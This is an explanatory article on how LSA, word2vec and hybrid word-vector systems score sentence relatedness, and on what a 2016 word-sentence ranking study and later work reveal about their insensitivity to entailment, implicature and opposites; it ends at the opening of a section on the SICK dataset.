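# Word Vectors and Implied Meaning: What Sentence Relatedness Tests Show About Entailment and Implicature

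## How word vectors produce a relatedness score for sentences

A distributional semantic model represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts where the word occurs in a large body of text. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) began in 1990 as a method for searching documents. A group at Google introduced the word2vec models in 2013. Both learn from raw text, without a dictionary or grammar. Psychologists use the resulting vectors to simulate human judgements and to balance the materials in their experiments.

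A researcher can use word vectors to compute how close two words are in meaning and, with one more step, how close two sentences are. Over large sets of sentence pairs, these scores often agree well with people's ratings. The reason they agree is less obvious, because two sentences can be close when they share words or a topic, but also when one follows from the other or hints at it. Human raters can draw on all of these connections at once.

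Relatedness is any closeness in meaning, including a shared topic, as with *surgeon* and *scalpel*. Similarity is having nearly the same meaning, as with *doctor* and *physician*. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), who give both examples in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, point out that similar pairs are always related but the reverse is often untrue.

One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. "A dog runs" entails "an animal moves", but not the reverse, since the animal might be a swimming fish. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it, and can take back without contradiction. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, discuss an example: "Jack and Jill got married". Most listeners will understand that the two married each other, but the speaker can add that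 they married their respective childhood friends without making the first sentence false. An entailment can't be taken back this way, because it is a contradiction to say that a dog is running and that no animal is moving.

### Words in similar contexts

All these models rely on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, argues that if similarity of distribution goes along with similarity of meaning, one can measure the first to estimate the second.

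Textbooks usually credit the idea to two linguists, the American Zellig Harris and the British J.R. Firth, who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) returns to their original writings and finds two rather different theories. For Firth, a word's company included the situation in which people used it, with the objects and actors present. Harris wanted to describe language from patterns in text alone, and LSA and word2vec are much closer to his theory. In one of his examples, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same surroundings, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some of theirs. A linguist could therefore work out which pair is closer in meaning without knowing what any of the words refers to.

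Sahlgren distinguishes two relations between words. Some words, such as *hermetically* and *sealed*, occur side by side. Others, such as *hungry* and *thirsty*, can fill the same gap in a sentence, as in "the wolf is ___". Counts of which words occur together capture the first relation, and counts of which words have the same neighbours capture the second. Neither relation amounts to entailment. A hungry wolf need not be thirsty, and opposites such as *hot* and *cold* often fill the same gap.

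### Latent semantic analysis

LSA is a count-based model, meaning it starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each piece of text. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, devised it to match search queries to documents that used different words for the same subject. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, turned it into a theory of how people learn vocabulary. They built their table from 4.6 million words of an encyclopedia for young students, with 60,768 rows, one per word, and 30,473 columns, one per text sample. Samples averaged 151 words, about the length of a long paragraph. Each cell held $f_{ij}$, the number of times word $i$ occurred in sample $j$.

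Raw counts overstate the importance of common words, so Landauer and Dumais replaced each count with a weighted value:

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\ln(1 + f_{ij})}{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\sum_k f_{ik}}$$

The logarithm reduces the effect of repetition, so ten occurrences in a paragraph count for more than one, but far less than ten times as much. $H_i$ is the entropy of the word, which is high for a word spread evenly over the whole encyclopedia (*the*, *however*) and low for one concentrated in a few articles. Dividing by $H_i$ gives more weight to words that are informative about the topic. A word that occurs in only one sample has an entropy of zero, which would mean dividing by zero, but the table included only words that occur in at least two samples.

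The next step is singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra that rewrites the table $X$ as a product of three simpler ones:

$$X = W S P^{\top}$$

$W$ has a row for each word, $P$ has a row for each text sample, and $S$ holds scaling values in order of size. Landauer and Dumais kept the 300 largest scaling values and set the rest to zero. Multiplying the tables back together then gives the closest 300-dimensional approximation to $X$ in the least-squares sense. Each word ends up with a vector of 300 numbers.

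Discarding information can improve word vectors, as a small example in *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) shows. The paper tabulates twelve words from nine titles of technical memos, five about human–computer interaction and four about graph theory. *Human* and *user* never occur in the same title, and the correlation between their rows is −.38, but both occur with *interface*, *computer* and *system*. After compression to two dimensions, the correlation between *human* and *user* rises to .94, while the correlation between *human* and the graph-theory term *minors* falls from −.29 to −.83. Two dimensions push most correlations towards the extremes, so the direction of the change matters and the exact figures mean little. The change comes from indirect evidence, since *human* and *user* occur with the same words.

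The larger test was a set of 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. For each question, Landauer and Dumais picked the alternative whose vector was closest to the target word's. LSA got 64.4% right, and applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5%. Much of LSA's accuracy came from the compression. Corrected for guessing, its score was 52.5% with 300 dimensions, about 16% with no compression, and about 13% with two or three dimensions.

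When LSA was tested on finding the best match for *physician*, it scored *nurse* (.47) slightly higher than *doctor* (.41). Landauer, Laham and Foltz found in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition* that pairs of opposites scored .18 on average and pairs of synonyms .17, compared with .01 for unrelated words. LSA is very good at telling related words from unrelated ones, but on this evidence it is much worse at identifying how they are related. This matters for entailment because a word usually rules out its opposite.

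### word2vec

The word2vec family learns by prediction. In its skip-gram version, the one that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe, a simple network moves through the text one word at a time and adjusts the vectors so that each word becomes a better predictor of its neighbours. Every word $w$ has two vectors, $v_w$ for when it is the word in the middle and $v'_w$ for when it is a neighbour. For a text of $T$ words, let $N(t)$ stand for the positions up to $c$ words before or after position $t$. Training maximises the average log probability of the neighbours:

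$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ \sum_{s \in N(t)} \log p(w_s \mid w_t), \qquad p(o \mid i) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{w} \exp(v'_w \cdot v_i)}$$

The dot product $v'_o \cdot v_i$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The sum in the denominator is slow to compute because it runs over the whole vocabulary, perhaps millions of words, at every step.

Mikolov and colleagues got around this with negative sampling. Instead of computing the full probability, the training procedure compares the true neighbour $o$ with $k$ words drawn at random, $n_1$ to $n_k$, and maximises

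$$\log \sigma(v'_o \cdot v_i) + \sum_{m=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_m} \cdot v_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the text contains "the dog barked". Training slightly raises the dot product of *dog* and *barked* and slightly lowers the dot product of *dog* and a random word, say *democracy*. For each real pair, 2 to 5 random words are enough with a large text, and 5 to 20 help with a small one. They are drawn in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so rare words come up somewhat more often than they would if drawn by frequency alone. Over billions of steps, *dog* and *puppy* move towards the same neighbour vectors and so towards each other, even if no sentence contains both.

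Mikolov and colleagues reduce the influence of very common words by deleting each occurrence of a word with probability $1 - \sqrt{t/f}$, where $f$ is the word's share of the text and $t$ is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses nearly 99% of its occurrences. This serves roughly the same purpose as entropy does in LSA.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that skip-gram with negative sampling, a word2vec method, in effect compresses a table, as LSA does. Each cell of the table holds the pointwise mutual information of a word and a neighbour (the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts), minus a constant. LSA takes a whole paragraph as a word's context, while word2vec takes a few words on each side, and the two compress their tables differently. Both produce static vectors, meaning that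 a word has the same vector in every sentence.

### From words to sentences

The usual way to get a vector for a sentence is to average the vectors of its words. For a sentence $A$ with words $a_1$ to $a_n$, the mean vector is

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{a_i}$$

Adding word vectors works better than one might expect. Mikolov and colleagues found that adding the vectors for *Russia* and *river* gives a result close to the vector for *Volga River*. Their explanation is that each vector encodes which neighbouring words are likely, on a logarithmic scale, so adding two vectors resembles multiplying two sets of probabilities. Words that are likely neighbours of both therefore score highest. Some researchers first scale every word vector to the same length, so that no single word dominates the average. Glasgow, Roos and colleagues did this in *Evaluating semantic models with word-sentence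 relatedness* (2016), and it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

The score for two sentences is then the cosine of the angle between their mean vectors:

$$\cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}) = \frac{\bar{a} \cdot \bar{b}}{\lVert \bar{a} \rVert\, \lVert \bar{b} \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \bar{a} \rVert$ is the length of the vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It depends on direction alone, so it makes no difference whether one averages the word vectors or merely adds them.

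A much cruder measure provides the natural comparison. Lexical overlap is the share of words that two sentences have in common, and the Dice coefficient measures it. With $X$ and $Y$ as the sets of distinct words in the two sentences,

$$\text{Dice}(X, Y) = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

Abdalla and colleagues compare "There was a lemon tree next to the house" with "The boy enjoyed reading under the lemon tree". The first has nine distinct words, the second has seven, and they share *the*, *lemon* and *tree*. Their Dice score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total, which is 6/16, or 0.375. If the second sentence is instead "The boy was an excellent football player", Dice is still 0.25, because both sentences contain *the* and *was*. A vector score that matches human ratings no better than Dice is no improvement on counting shared words.

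Now a toy example with two-dimensional vectors. Let *dog* be (3, 1), *runs* (2, 2), *animal* (2, 1) and *moves* (1, 2). The mean vector of "dog runs" is (2.5, 1.5), and that of "animal moves" is (1.5, 1.5). The cosine is

$$\frac{2.5 \times 1.5 + 1.5 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{8.5} \times \sqrt{4.5}} = \frac{6}{6.18} \approx 0.97$$

The Dice score for this pair is zero because the sentences share no words, so the vectors capture a relation that word counting misses. But cosine is symmetric, because $\bar{a} \cdot \bar{b}$ equals $\bar{b} \cdot \bar{a}$, so the score for "animal moves" against "dog runs" is also 0.97. Entailment is not symmetric, yet any threshold that accepts "dog runs, therefore animal moves" will also accept "animal moves, therefore dog runs".

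Word order disappears even earlier, in the averaging. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words, so they have the same mean vector and a cosine of exactly 1. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) gives the example of an angry dog that bites a sleeping snake. The sentence in which a sleeping dog bites the angry snake has the same vector, as does a random jumble of the words.

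LSA's inventors acknowledged both limits. Landauer, Laham and Foltz wrote that their analysis yields only "unsigned continuous similarities" and so cannot represent logical or causal relations. They also tested LSA on items modeled on a well-known reasoning experiment. In that experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken young woman who cares about social justice, and most rate it likelier that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 12 of 14 items of this kind, LSA scored the description as more similar to the narrower category than to the broader one. The three researchers took this as support for LSA, because people make the same mistake. The result may well support LSA as a model of human error, but it counts against using LSA scores to judge entailment.

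Neither limit applies to every possible vector model. Landauer and Dumais remarked that scores could be asymmetric if the dimensions were weighted unequally and the weights varied from one comparison to the next. Contextual models are neural networks, such as transformers, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so they can give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" different vectors. The cosine between two such sentence vectors is still symmetric.

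### Scoring a model against people

To test a model, researchers collect human ratings for a set of sentence pairs and correlate them with the model's scores. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fall on a straight line. With $h_i$ as the human rating for pair $i$, $m_i$ as the model's score, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ as the averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

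The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the ordering counts. Suppose people rate three pairs 5, 2 and 1, and their cosines are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.10. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.70, because the model gives the first two pairs almost the same score, while people rated them far apart. Both measures run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship.

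Raters disagree about how related sentences are, which limits how well any model can match their scores. Split-half reliability estimates this limit. Abdalla and colleagues had several people judge each item, split the judgements randomly into two halves, computed scores from each half and took the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 1,000 repetitions was 0.84. A high correlation means that a new group of raters would produce much the same ranking.

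The ceiling for a model is higher than the split-half correlation of 0.84, because each half contains only half of the judgements and is noisier than the full set. The usual correction for this, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a reliability of about 0.91 for the full set, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.95 (the square root of 0.91). The split-half figure is a rough guide, more useful for spotting bad data than for deciding that a model can't be improved.

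A high correlation is also weak evidence of how a method works. Landauer, Laham and Foltz graded student essays using LSA with mean word vectors, which ignore word order. On three sets of essays, the LSA grades correlated .80, .64 and .84 with the average grade of two expert readers, whose own grades correlated .83, .65 and .82 with each other. The readers presumably understood the sentences, while LSA could not have told "the heart pumps blood to the lungs" from "the lungs pump blood to the heart". Its grades still agreed with the readers' about as well as the readers agreed with each other. The researchers offered two explanations. Either word order in those essays mostly repeats what the choice of words already conveys, or LSA and human readers use different but equally useful information.

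Both explanations depend on what the test set contains. Students seldom write essays that have all the right words in the wrong relations. If five pairs in a set of a thousand are reversals like the one with the dog and the man, a model can fail on all five with little effect on its correlation. Landauer and colleagues themselves warned users of LSA to expect agreement with people only on averages over many pairs, not on the particular words of a particular sentence.

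## Ranking sentences against a single word: the 2016 Johns Hopkins study

Landauer's warning suggests that even when a system agrees well with people on average, we should read the particular sentences where it doesn't. Glasgow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University did this in 2016. They collected human rankings for 775 pairs of one word and one short sentence, ran four existing systems on the same pairs, and looked at the sentences that the best system had misplaced. They concluded that some of these systems predict human judgements closely but are insensitive to what sentences entail and imply. The correlations support the claim of close agreement, but the claim about entailment and implicature depends on a handful of example sentences, which need a closer look.

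### The ranking task

The study has 25 target words, among them *family*, *storm*, *eat*, *speak*, *small* and *door*, and 31 sentences for each. The sentences are deliberately plain because they come from a brain-imaging project in which people read sentences inside a scanner. Aguirre-Celis and Miikkulainen (2022), in *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features*, describe a collection of 240 sentences that uses 242 content words. All the sentences are in the active voice and past tense and have no relative clauses. A typical one is "The family survived the powerful hurricane." Because the grammar is so simple, most of what a reader infers from these sentences has to come from the content words and general knowledge.

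Asking people to rate relatedness from, say, 1 to 5 has a drawback: one person's 3 may be another person's 4. Glasgow and colleagues used best-worst scaling instead, under its other name, maximum difference scaling. On each trial a participant saw a target word and three sentences, and picked the sentence most related to the word and the one least related to it. There were 155 trials for each target word. Fifty-five people took part, and the researchers kept the data from 47. The score of a sentence is

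$$s = \frac{B - W}{N}$$

where $B$ is the number of times people picked it as most related, $W$ the number of times they picked it as least related, and $N$ the number of times it appeared. The score runs from −1 to 1. A sentence that appears 15 times, comes top nine times and bottom twice scores 7/15, or about 0.47.

Picking the best and the worst of three sentences also fixes the middle one, so each trial settles three comparisons. The 155 trials therefore settle 465, which is the number of different pairs that 31 sentences can form. This means one pass through the trials can compare every sentence with every other sentence once, as in a round-robin tournament, with each sentence appearing 15 times. The top sentence in a trial beats two others, the bottom one loses to two, and the middle one wins once and loses once, so $B - W$ is half the difference between a sentence's wins and losses.

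Five trials per sentence is a lot by later standards. *SemRel2024* (2024), a collection of sentence-relatedness data in 13 languages, uses sets of four and cites earlier work in which about two sets per item gave reliable scores.

Twenty of the participants also did a simpler task, ordering the sentences for a word directly. The group rankings from the two tasks differed by an average of 1.3 places out of 31, about as much as the rankings varied within either task. Direct ordering was roughly seven times faster. When a system puts a sentence 15 places away from where people put it, noise in the human ranking is therefore not a plausible explanation.

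For *family*, people ranked "The parent watched the sick child" above "The priest approached the lonely family", so they weren't just looking for the target word.

### The four systems

The simplest system was an n-gram model, which uses counts of short word sequences. LSA and word2vec work as described earlier, and the study used the skip-gram version of word2vec.

The last system, Ebiquity, comes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and is a hybrid. Han, Kashyap and colleagues (2013), in *UMBC EBIQUITY-CORE*, explain how it compares two words. It starts with a form of LSA over three billion words of web text. Landauer and Dumais counted words in paragraphs, whereas Ebiquity's table counts how often each of some 29,000 words and phrases occurs within a few words of each of the others. Singular value decomposition again reduces the table to 300 dimensions. The system then adds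 a bonus from WordNet, a hand-built database of English that records, for instance, which words are synonyms and which name a kind of something else:

$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \text{LSA}(x, y) + 0.5\,e^{-0.25\,D(x, y)}$$

$D$ is the distance between the two words in WordNet. Synonyms have a distance of 0 and gain 0.5. A word and its immediate broader term, like *dog* and *canine*, have a distance of 1 and gain 0.39. Some looser links have a distance of 2 and gain 0.30. Pairs without any of these links gain nothing, and the total can't exceed 1.

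Han and colleagues added the bonus because text alone gives related words scores too close to those of interchangeable ones. In their LSA model, *doctor* and *physician* scored 0.78, but *doctor* and *hospital* scored 0.47. A program that used their method came first among 89 entries in a 2013 competition for scoring sentence similarity.

Ebiquity could already compare a word with a sentence. For LSA and word2vec, Glasgow and colleagues took the cosine between the target word's vector and the sentence's mean vector, after the scaling mentioned earlier. Ebiquity's own LSA part works in much the same way. If $t$ is the target's vector and $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the vectors of the words in the sentence, all of length 1, the score comes to

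$$\cos(t, \bar{u}) = \frac{t \cdot u_1 + t \cdot u_2 + \dots + t \cdot u_n}{\lVert u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n \rVert}$$

The numerator adds up the cosines between the target and each word of the sentence. The denominator depends only on the sentence, so it is the same for every target. A mean-vector score is therefore a rescaled sum of word-to-word scores. If the sentence contains *visited* and *prison*, each has a fixed closeness to *tourist*, and *prison* does not change what *visited* adds to the sum. This matters for some of the errors below.

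### What a correlation of 0.78 is worth

Glasgow and colleagues also built two simple baselines. The word-spotting baseline ranks sentences that contain the target word above those that don't. The related-word baseline puts sentences with the target word first, then sentences with a word related to it, then everything else. Both baselines order the sentences within each group at random. The researchers simulated each baseline 1,000 times per target word.

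The table gives the Spearman correlation of each system with the human rankings.

| System | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| n-gram model | 0.39 |
| Word-spotting baseline | 0.46 |
| LSA | 0.72 |
| Related-word baseline | 0.76 |
| word2vec | 0.78 |
| Ebiquity | 0.80 |

The two baseline figures are bounds of a 95% confidence interval from the simulations, not averages. They are presumably the upper bounds, since Glasgow and colleagues treat beating them as a success. If so, a typical run of either baseline would score lower.

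LSA and word2vec do much better than the word-spotting baseline, so they plainly capture much more than repeated words. But word-spotting is a weak comparison for methods designed to find related words. The related-word baseline is more informative because it uses only word association. It doesn't represent who did what in a sentence, draw inferences, or distinguish degrees of relatedness between words. Any benefit a system gets from understanding the sentence should appear as a margin above this baseline. LSA scores 0.04 below it, word2vec 0.02 above it, and Ebiquity 0.04 above it.

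It may seem odd that three unordered groups can get so far. A little algebra shows why. Suppose people's ranking never crosses the groups, so that every sentence with the target word stands above every sentence with a related word, and so on. A system that knows only the groups, and guesses within them, will then have an average correlation of

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_g (n_g^3 - n_g)}{n^3 - n}$$

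where $n$ is the number of sentences and $n_g$ the number in group $g$. Take some invented sizes for the 31 sentences: six contain the target, ten contain a related word and fifteen contain neither. The formula gives 0.85. A system that can only pick out the six sentences with the target word gets 0.47. Most of the order in a list like this lies between the groups, and a correlation rewards a system for getting that coarse order right. The real rankings were less tidy, since participants fairly often put a sentence with a related word above one with the target word itself.

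Glasgow and colleagues conclude from the narrow margins that word2vec and Ebiquity must be picking up some further conceptual structure, since both did better than the three groups allow. They are probably right, because the 95% bound is a strict standard. But that structure may have nothing to do with inference. Association comes in degrees, which the baseline ignores, so a system can gain on the baseline for *storm* just by scoring *hurricane* above *rain*.

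The baseline also has an unfair advantage as a rival system. Someone has to decide which words count as related to the target, and a person who lists *negotiate* under *speak* has already made the connection that the systems are supposed to make. The baseline is still useful for comparison because it shows how high a score can go without any grasp of whole sentences.

The overall figures don't show the large differences between target words. On *storm*, Ebiquity did much better than the rest. On *family*, the n-gram model did much worse than the other three. On *speak*, all four did about equally badly.

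### The misplaced sentences

To find out what was going wrong, Glasgow and colleagues examined the results for individual sentences, mainly Ebiquity's. Its ranks were mostly close to the human ones, but for several target words some sentences were more than 15 places off. A correlation of 0.80 over 31 sentences corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 5.7 places, so these are outliers. The table lists the examples the researchers discuss, where a rank of 1 means most related.

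| Target word | Sentence | Human rank | Ebiquity rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *small* | The girl dropped the shiny dime. | 5 | 30 |
| *small* | The dime was new. | 7 | 23 |
| *small* | The mouse ran into the forest. | 11 | 22 |
| *speak* | The commander negotiated with the council. | 7 | 24 |
| *speak* | The author interviewed the scientist after the flood. | 6 | 18 |
| *door* | The wealthy couple left the theater. | 10 | 24 |
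| *tourist* | The minister visited the prison. | 23 | 8 |
| *small* | The big horse drank from the lake. | 30 | 7 |
| *spring* | The park was empty in winter. | 25 | 7 |

Participants ranked the dime sentences above some that apply the word *small* to things that aren't typically small. Glasgow and colleagues offer the dimes as a case of missed entailment, but the sentence about the girl doesn't entail that anything is small in the way that "Bob was murdered", their own example, entails "Bob is dead". A dime is a small coin, but that is a fact about American money, and the meaning of "dime" doesn't rule out a large one. "Small" is also relative, since a dime is big next to a grain of rice. The raters used their knowledge of what dimes are typically like, and the mouse is the same kind of case.

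*Negotiate* and *interview* come closer to entailing *speak*. Two people who negotiate nearly always speak, and many dictionaries would define an interview as a conversation. But diplomats can negotiate in writing, and reporters can interview by email. The same gap probably explains part of the bad results for *speak* in all four systems, because, as Glasgow and colleagues point out, many of its sentences contain *interview* or *negotiate*.

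The sentence about the couple leaving the theater requires an inference about the situation. It doesn't mention a door, but people know how one leaves a building. The system made the opposite error with the prison sentence and ranked it too high. Tourists visit places, so *visited* pulls the sentence towards *tourist*. People took *prison* into account, decided that the minister was probably not on holiday, and ranked the sentence 15 places lower than Ebiquity did. A score based on mean vectors can't make this adjustment, because *prison* can add little to the total and can't cancel what *visited* contributes.

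Glasgow and colleagues use "implicature" for cases like the theater, and they define it as something highly likely but not certain to be true. Their example is that "Bob was buried" suggests that Bob is dead. This notion is wider than the usual one, because Bob's death is likely given how the world works, whatever the speaker means to convey. The same is true of the theater door. "Likely inference from world knowledge" would be a better name for nearly everything in the first seven rows of the table.

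### Opposites

Ebiquity made a different kind of mistake with the horse and park sentences. *Big* is the opposite of *small*, and *winter* and *spring* exclude each other. People ranked both sentences near the bottom, but Ebiquity ranked each one seventh out of 31.

This follows from the distributional hypothesis, because opposites share most of their contexts. People say the same sorts of things about big horses and small ones. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), on building a database of Turkish word relations, gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". A model that learns from contexts will put *hot* and *cold* close together because the rest of the sentence is the same. LSA, as noted earlier, scored pairs of opposites about as high as pairs of synonyms.

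Glasgow and colleagues argue that this is partly because people were asked to judge relatedness while the systems measure similarity, and that different instructions might have produced rankings closer to Ebiquity's. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fit the results neatly. In the broad sense of relatedness, *big* and *small* are very closely related, so a participant could well have put the big horse near the top. Most participants evidently took the question to be something like "which sentence best fits the idea of smallness?" Later projects give more detailed instructions. The annotators for *SemRel2024* chose the pair of sentences closest in meaning, and their guidelines explained that sharing something specific counts for more than sharing a loose topic. Other test sets ask people to rate similarity alone, such as Hill, Reichart and Korhonen's *SimLex-999*, where *Freud* and *psychology*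 get a low rating despite the obvious link.

Word lists can also help with the problem. Han and colleagues tried a penalty based on a list of opposites from WordNet. Whenever their program matched a word in one sentence with its opposite in the other, it removed the credit for the match and subtracted another half point before averaging over the sentence. On eight sets of sentence pairs from an earlier competition, the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.6826 to 0.6871. Nearly all of the gain came from two sets of short video descriptions, where the correlation rose by about 0.02. The other six barely changed, and three of them got slightly worse. Han and colleagues left the penalty out of their winning program to keep it simple.

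That was a sensible decision for winning the competition, and it helps explain why errors like the big horse persist. Opposites were evidently rare enough in those benchmarks that ignoring them barely lowered a system's score. When Glasgow and colleagues ran a system from the same family on lists with *big* in the sentences and *small* as the target, the mistake became one of the most visible in the study.

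Counter-fitting, a related repair, adjusts trained word vectors so that synonyms move closer together and opposites move further apart. It too needs lists of synonyms and opposites, so the information used to separate *hot* from *cold* comes from a dictionary rather than from text.

Newer models still have the problem, at least when similarity is measured by cosine. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on a very large graph of Turkish synonyms, notes that later studies found that transformer models' vectors still mix up opposites with synonyms. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the same weakness in text encoders, the neural networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, to the distributional hypothesis. It reports that extra training on examples generated by a large language model made the encoder considerably better at negation without hurting its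 general performance.

The most informative recent result, from *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026), distinguishes what a model has learned from what its cosines show. Diera and Scherp tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (synonyms, opposites, broader terms and narrower terms), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. Cosines barely separated synonyms from opposites. In GPT-2 and Llama, the scores for all kinds of pair drifted towards nearly the same high value, and only a slight difference reappeared in Llama's last layer.

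Diera and Scherp then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the relation between the two words from a model's internal activations. Random guessing among the five options would be right a fifth of the time. The probe's best accuracy on opposites was 0.68 for Pythia, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.98 for Llama. Opposites were the easiest relation to detect, and synonyms were the hardest, at 0.74 for Llama.

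The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the probes used words in short template sentences, while the cosines used the bare words. Only the probes learned from labelled examples. Still, a gap this wide means that Llama's activations encode the difference between *hot* and *cold* and that the cosine doesn't reflect it. This suggests that in the ranking study, a low score on sentences with opposites can come from the measure as well as the vectors. Glasgow and colleagues tested static vectors, so they couldn't have distinguished these two causes.

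### How much the examples prove

The abstract of the 2016 paper generalises from these errors to the systems as a group, but nearly all the evidence comes from Ebiquity, which isn't a pure distributional model. Part of its score comes from WordNet, so its errors could come from the WordNet bonus, the text part or the way the two combine. The paper gives no ranks from LSA or word2vec for the dime sentences. Those models learn from different text with different methods, and one of them may well have put *dime* nearer to *small*. The only error that Glasgow and colleagues attribute to all the systems is the failure to connect *speak* with *interview* and *negotiate*.

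The gap in the evidence hardly matters for some of the errors. LSA and word2vec scored sentences by mean vectors, so the formula above applies to them directly, and *prison* could not have changed the contribution of *visited* in either model. They might still have ranked the prison sentence correctly by luck, if *visited* was far from *tourist* in their vectors.

The researchers also chose the examples after seeing the results, by looking for explanations of the large discrepancies. This is useful for finding ideas but a poor way to test them. Only five of the nine sentences in the table are more than 15 places out, and the theater sentence is 14 out. The researchers don't count how many of the large misses involve an inference, how many involve opposites and how many have no obvious cause. They also don't count how many sentences that called for an inference Ebiquity ranked correctly. If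 there were many, "not sensitive to entailment" would be the wrong description.

A large miss also lowers the overall score surprisingly little. The first dime sentence, ranked 25 places out of position, takes about 0.13 off the correlation for *small*, but only 0.005 off the average over 25 target words. A system could make one such error for every fifth word and lose only 0.025 overall, about the difference between the scores of word2vec and Ebiquity.

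The most serious doubt is whether the raters were inferring anything from the sentences. The paper reports their rankings but no explanations from them. They may have thought about the girl and her coin, or they may have just associated *dime* with *small*, as they associate *snow* with *white*. If they made only the association, the system's mistake was a missing link between two words. Better word vectors could supply that link and move the sentence up the ranking without enabling the system to draw inferences. The same may be true of the mouse sentence and the two sentences for *speak*.

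The theater and prison examples are harder to explain by word association alone. *Left* can go with a tip or a message as easily as with a building, and neither *left* nor *theater* strongly suggests a door, so the inference comes from combining them. Combining *visited* with *prison* makes tourism a less likely inference. The sentence about the parent and the sick child, which people ranked above the one about the lonely family, might be another such example, but *parent* and *child* are so strongly associated with *family* that word vectors could rank it correctly.

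Perhaps two sentences in the study's 775 pairs seem to need some understanding of the whole sentence. These two examples are enough to show that mean vectors can go wrong in this way, but not how often they do, or that inference is the general difference between mean vectors and people.

A stricter test would hold word association fixed and change only what the sentence implies. For *door*, one could compare "The wealthy couple left the theater" with a sentence about the same couple and theater in which nobody enters or leaves, using a verb as close to *door* as *left* is. If people ranked the two sentences far apart and the system ranked them equally, association couldn't explain the human preference. Glasgow and colleagues report no such comparison, although later tests of implicature do use matched controls.

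### Later use of the data

Glasgow and colleagues released all the sentences and rankings. The later studies that credit them have mostly wanted the sentences.

Anderson, Lalor and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Regions of a Cortical Network Commonly Encode the Meaning of Words*, reanalysed brain scans of 14 people who had read the 240 sentences. They described each word by human ratings on 65 features of experience, such as colour, sound and emotion, and each sentence by the average over its content words. They aimed to recover a sentence's features from a reader's brain activity. They held out two sentences at a time and trained on the rest, after removing every sentence that shared a content word with either of the two. This left an average of 218 of the 238 sentences for training. Removing them prevents a system from succeeding merely because it has seen the same word before, and the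 ranking study had no such safeguard.

The method worked in 22 regions across both sides of the brain. Its sentence descriptions ignore word order, as mean word vectors do. A simple average of word meanings is evidently enough to tell, most of the time, which of two everyday sentences a person was reading, and it does well in the rankings for the same reason.

Aguirre-Celis and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Characterizing the Effect of Sentence Context on Word Meanings*, looked more directly at what a sentence adds to its words. They took 64 of the sentences and asked 27 volunteers whether a word had more or less of some attribute in a sentence than it usually has, such as *politician* in "The politician celebrated at the hotel". The questions were hard, and any two respondents agreed only 47% of the time, compared with about a third for random answers.

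The researchers kept the 1,966 of 3,600 questions on which at least three of four respondents agreed. A neural network they had trained on the brain scans matched people's answers to these questions 54% of the time, against 45% for a chance model. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and it comes from the questions on which people agreed most. People may well adjust the meaning of a word to its sentence, as the participants in the ranking study seem to have done with the minister in the prison, but it is much harder to get them to agree on the adjustment than on which sentence goes best with *tourist*.

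## SICK: sentence pairs rated for both relatedness and entailment

Few sentences in the Johns Hopkins study clearly required a reader to combine the meanings of their words. Two years earlier, a group in Trento, Italy, had built a much larger collection meant to require this throughout, called SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge). Composition is the step from the meanings of words to the meaning of a sentence. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) describes the collection and the contest that used it. SICK has 9,840 pairs of English sentences, each with both a relatedness rating and an entailment label, so one can check directly how closely the two correspond.

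### From captions to sentence pairs

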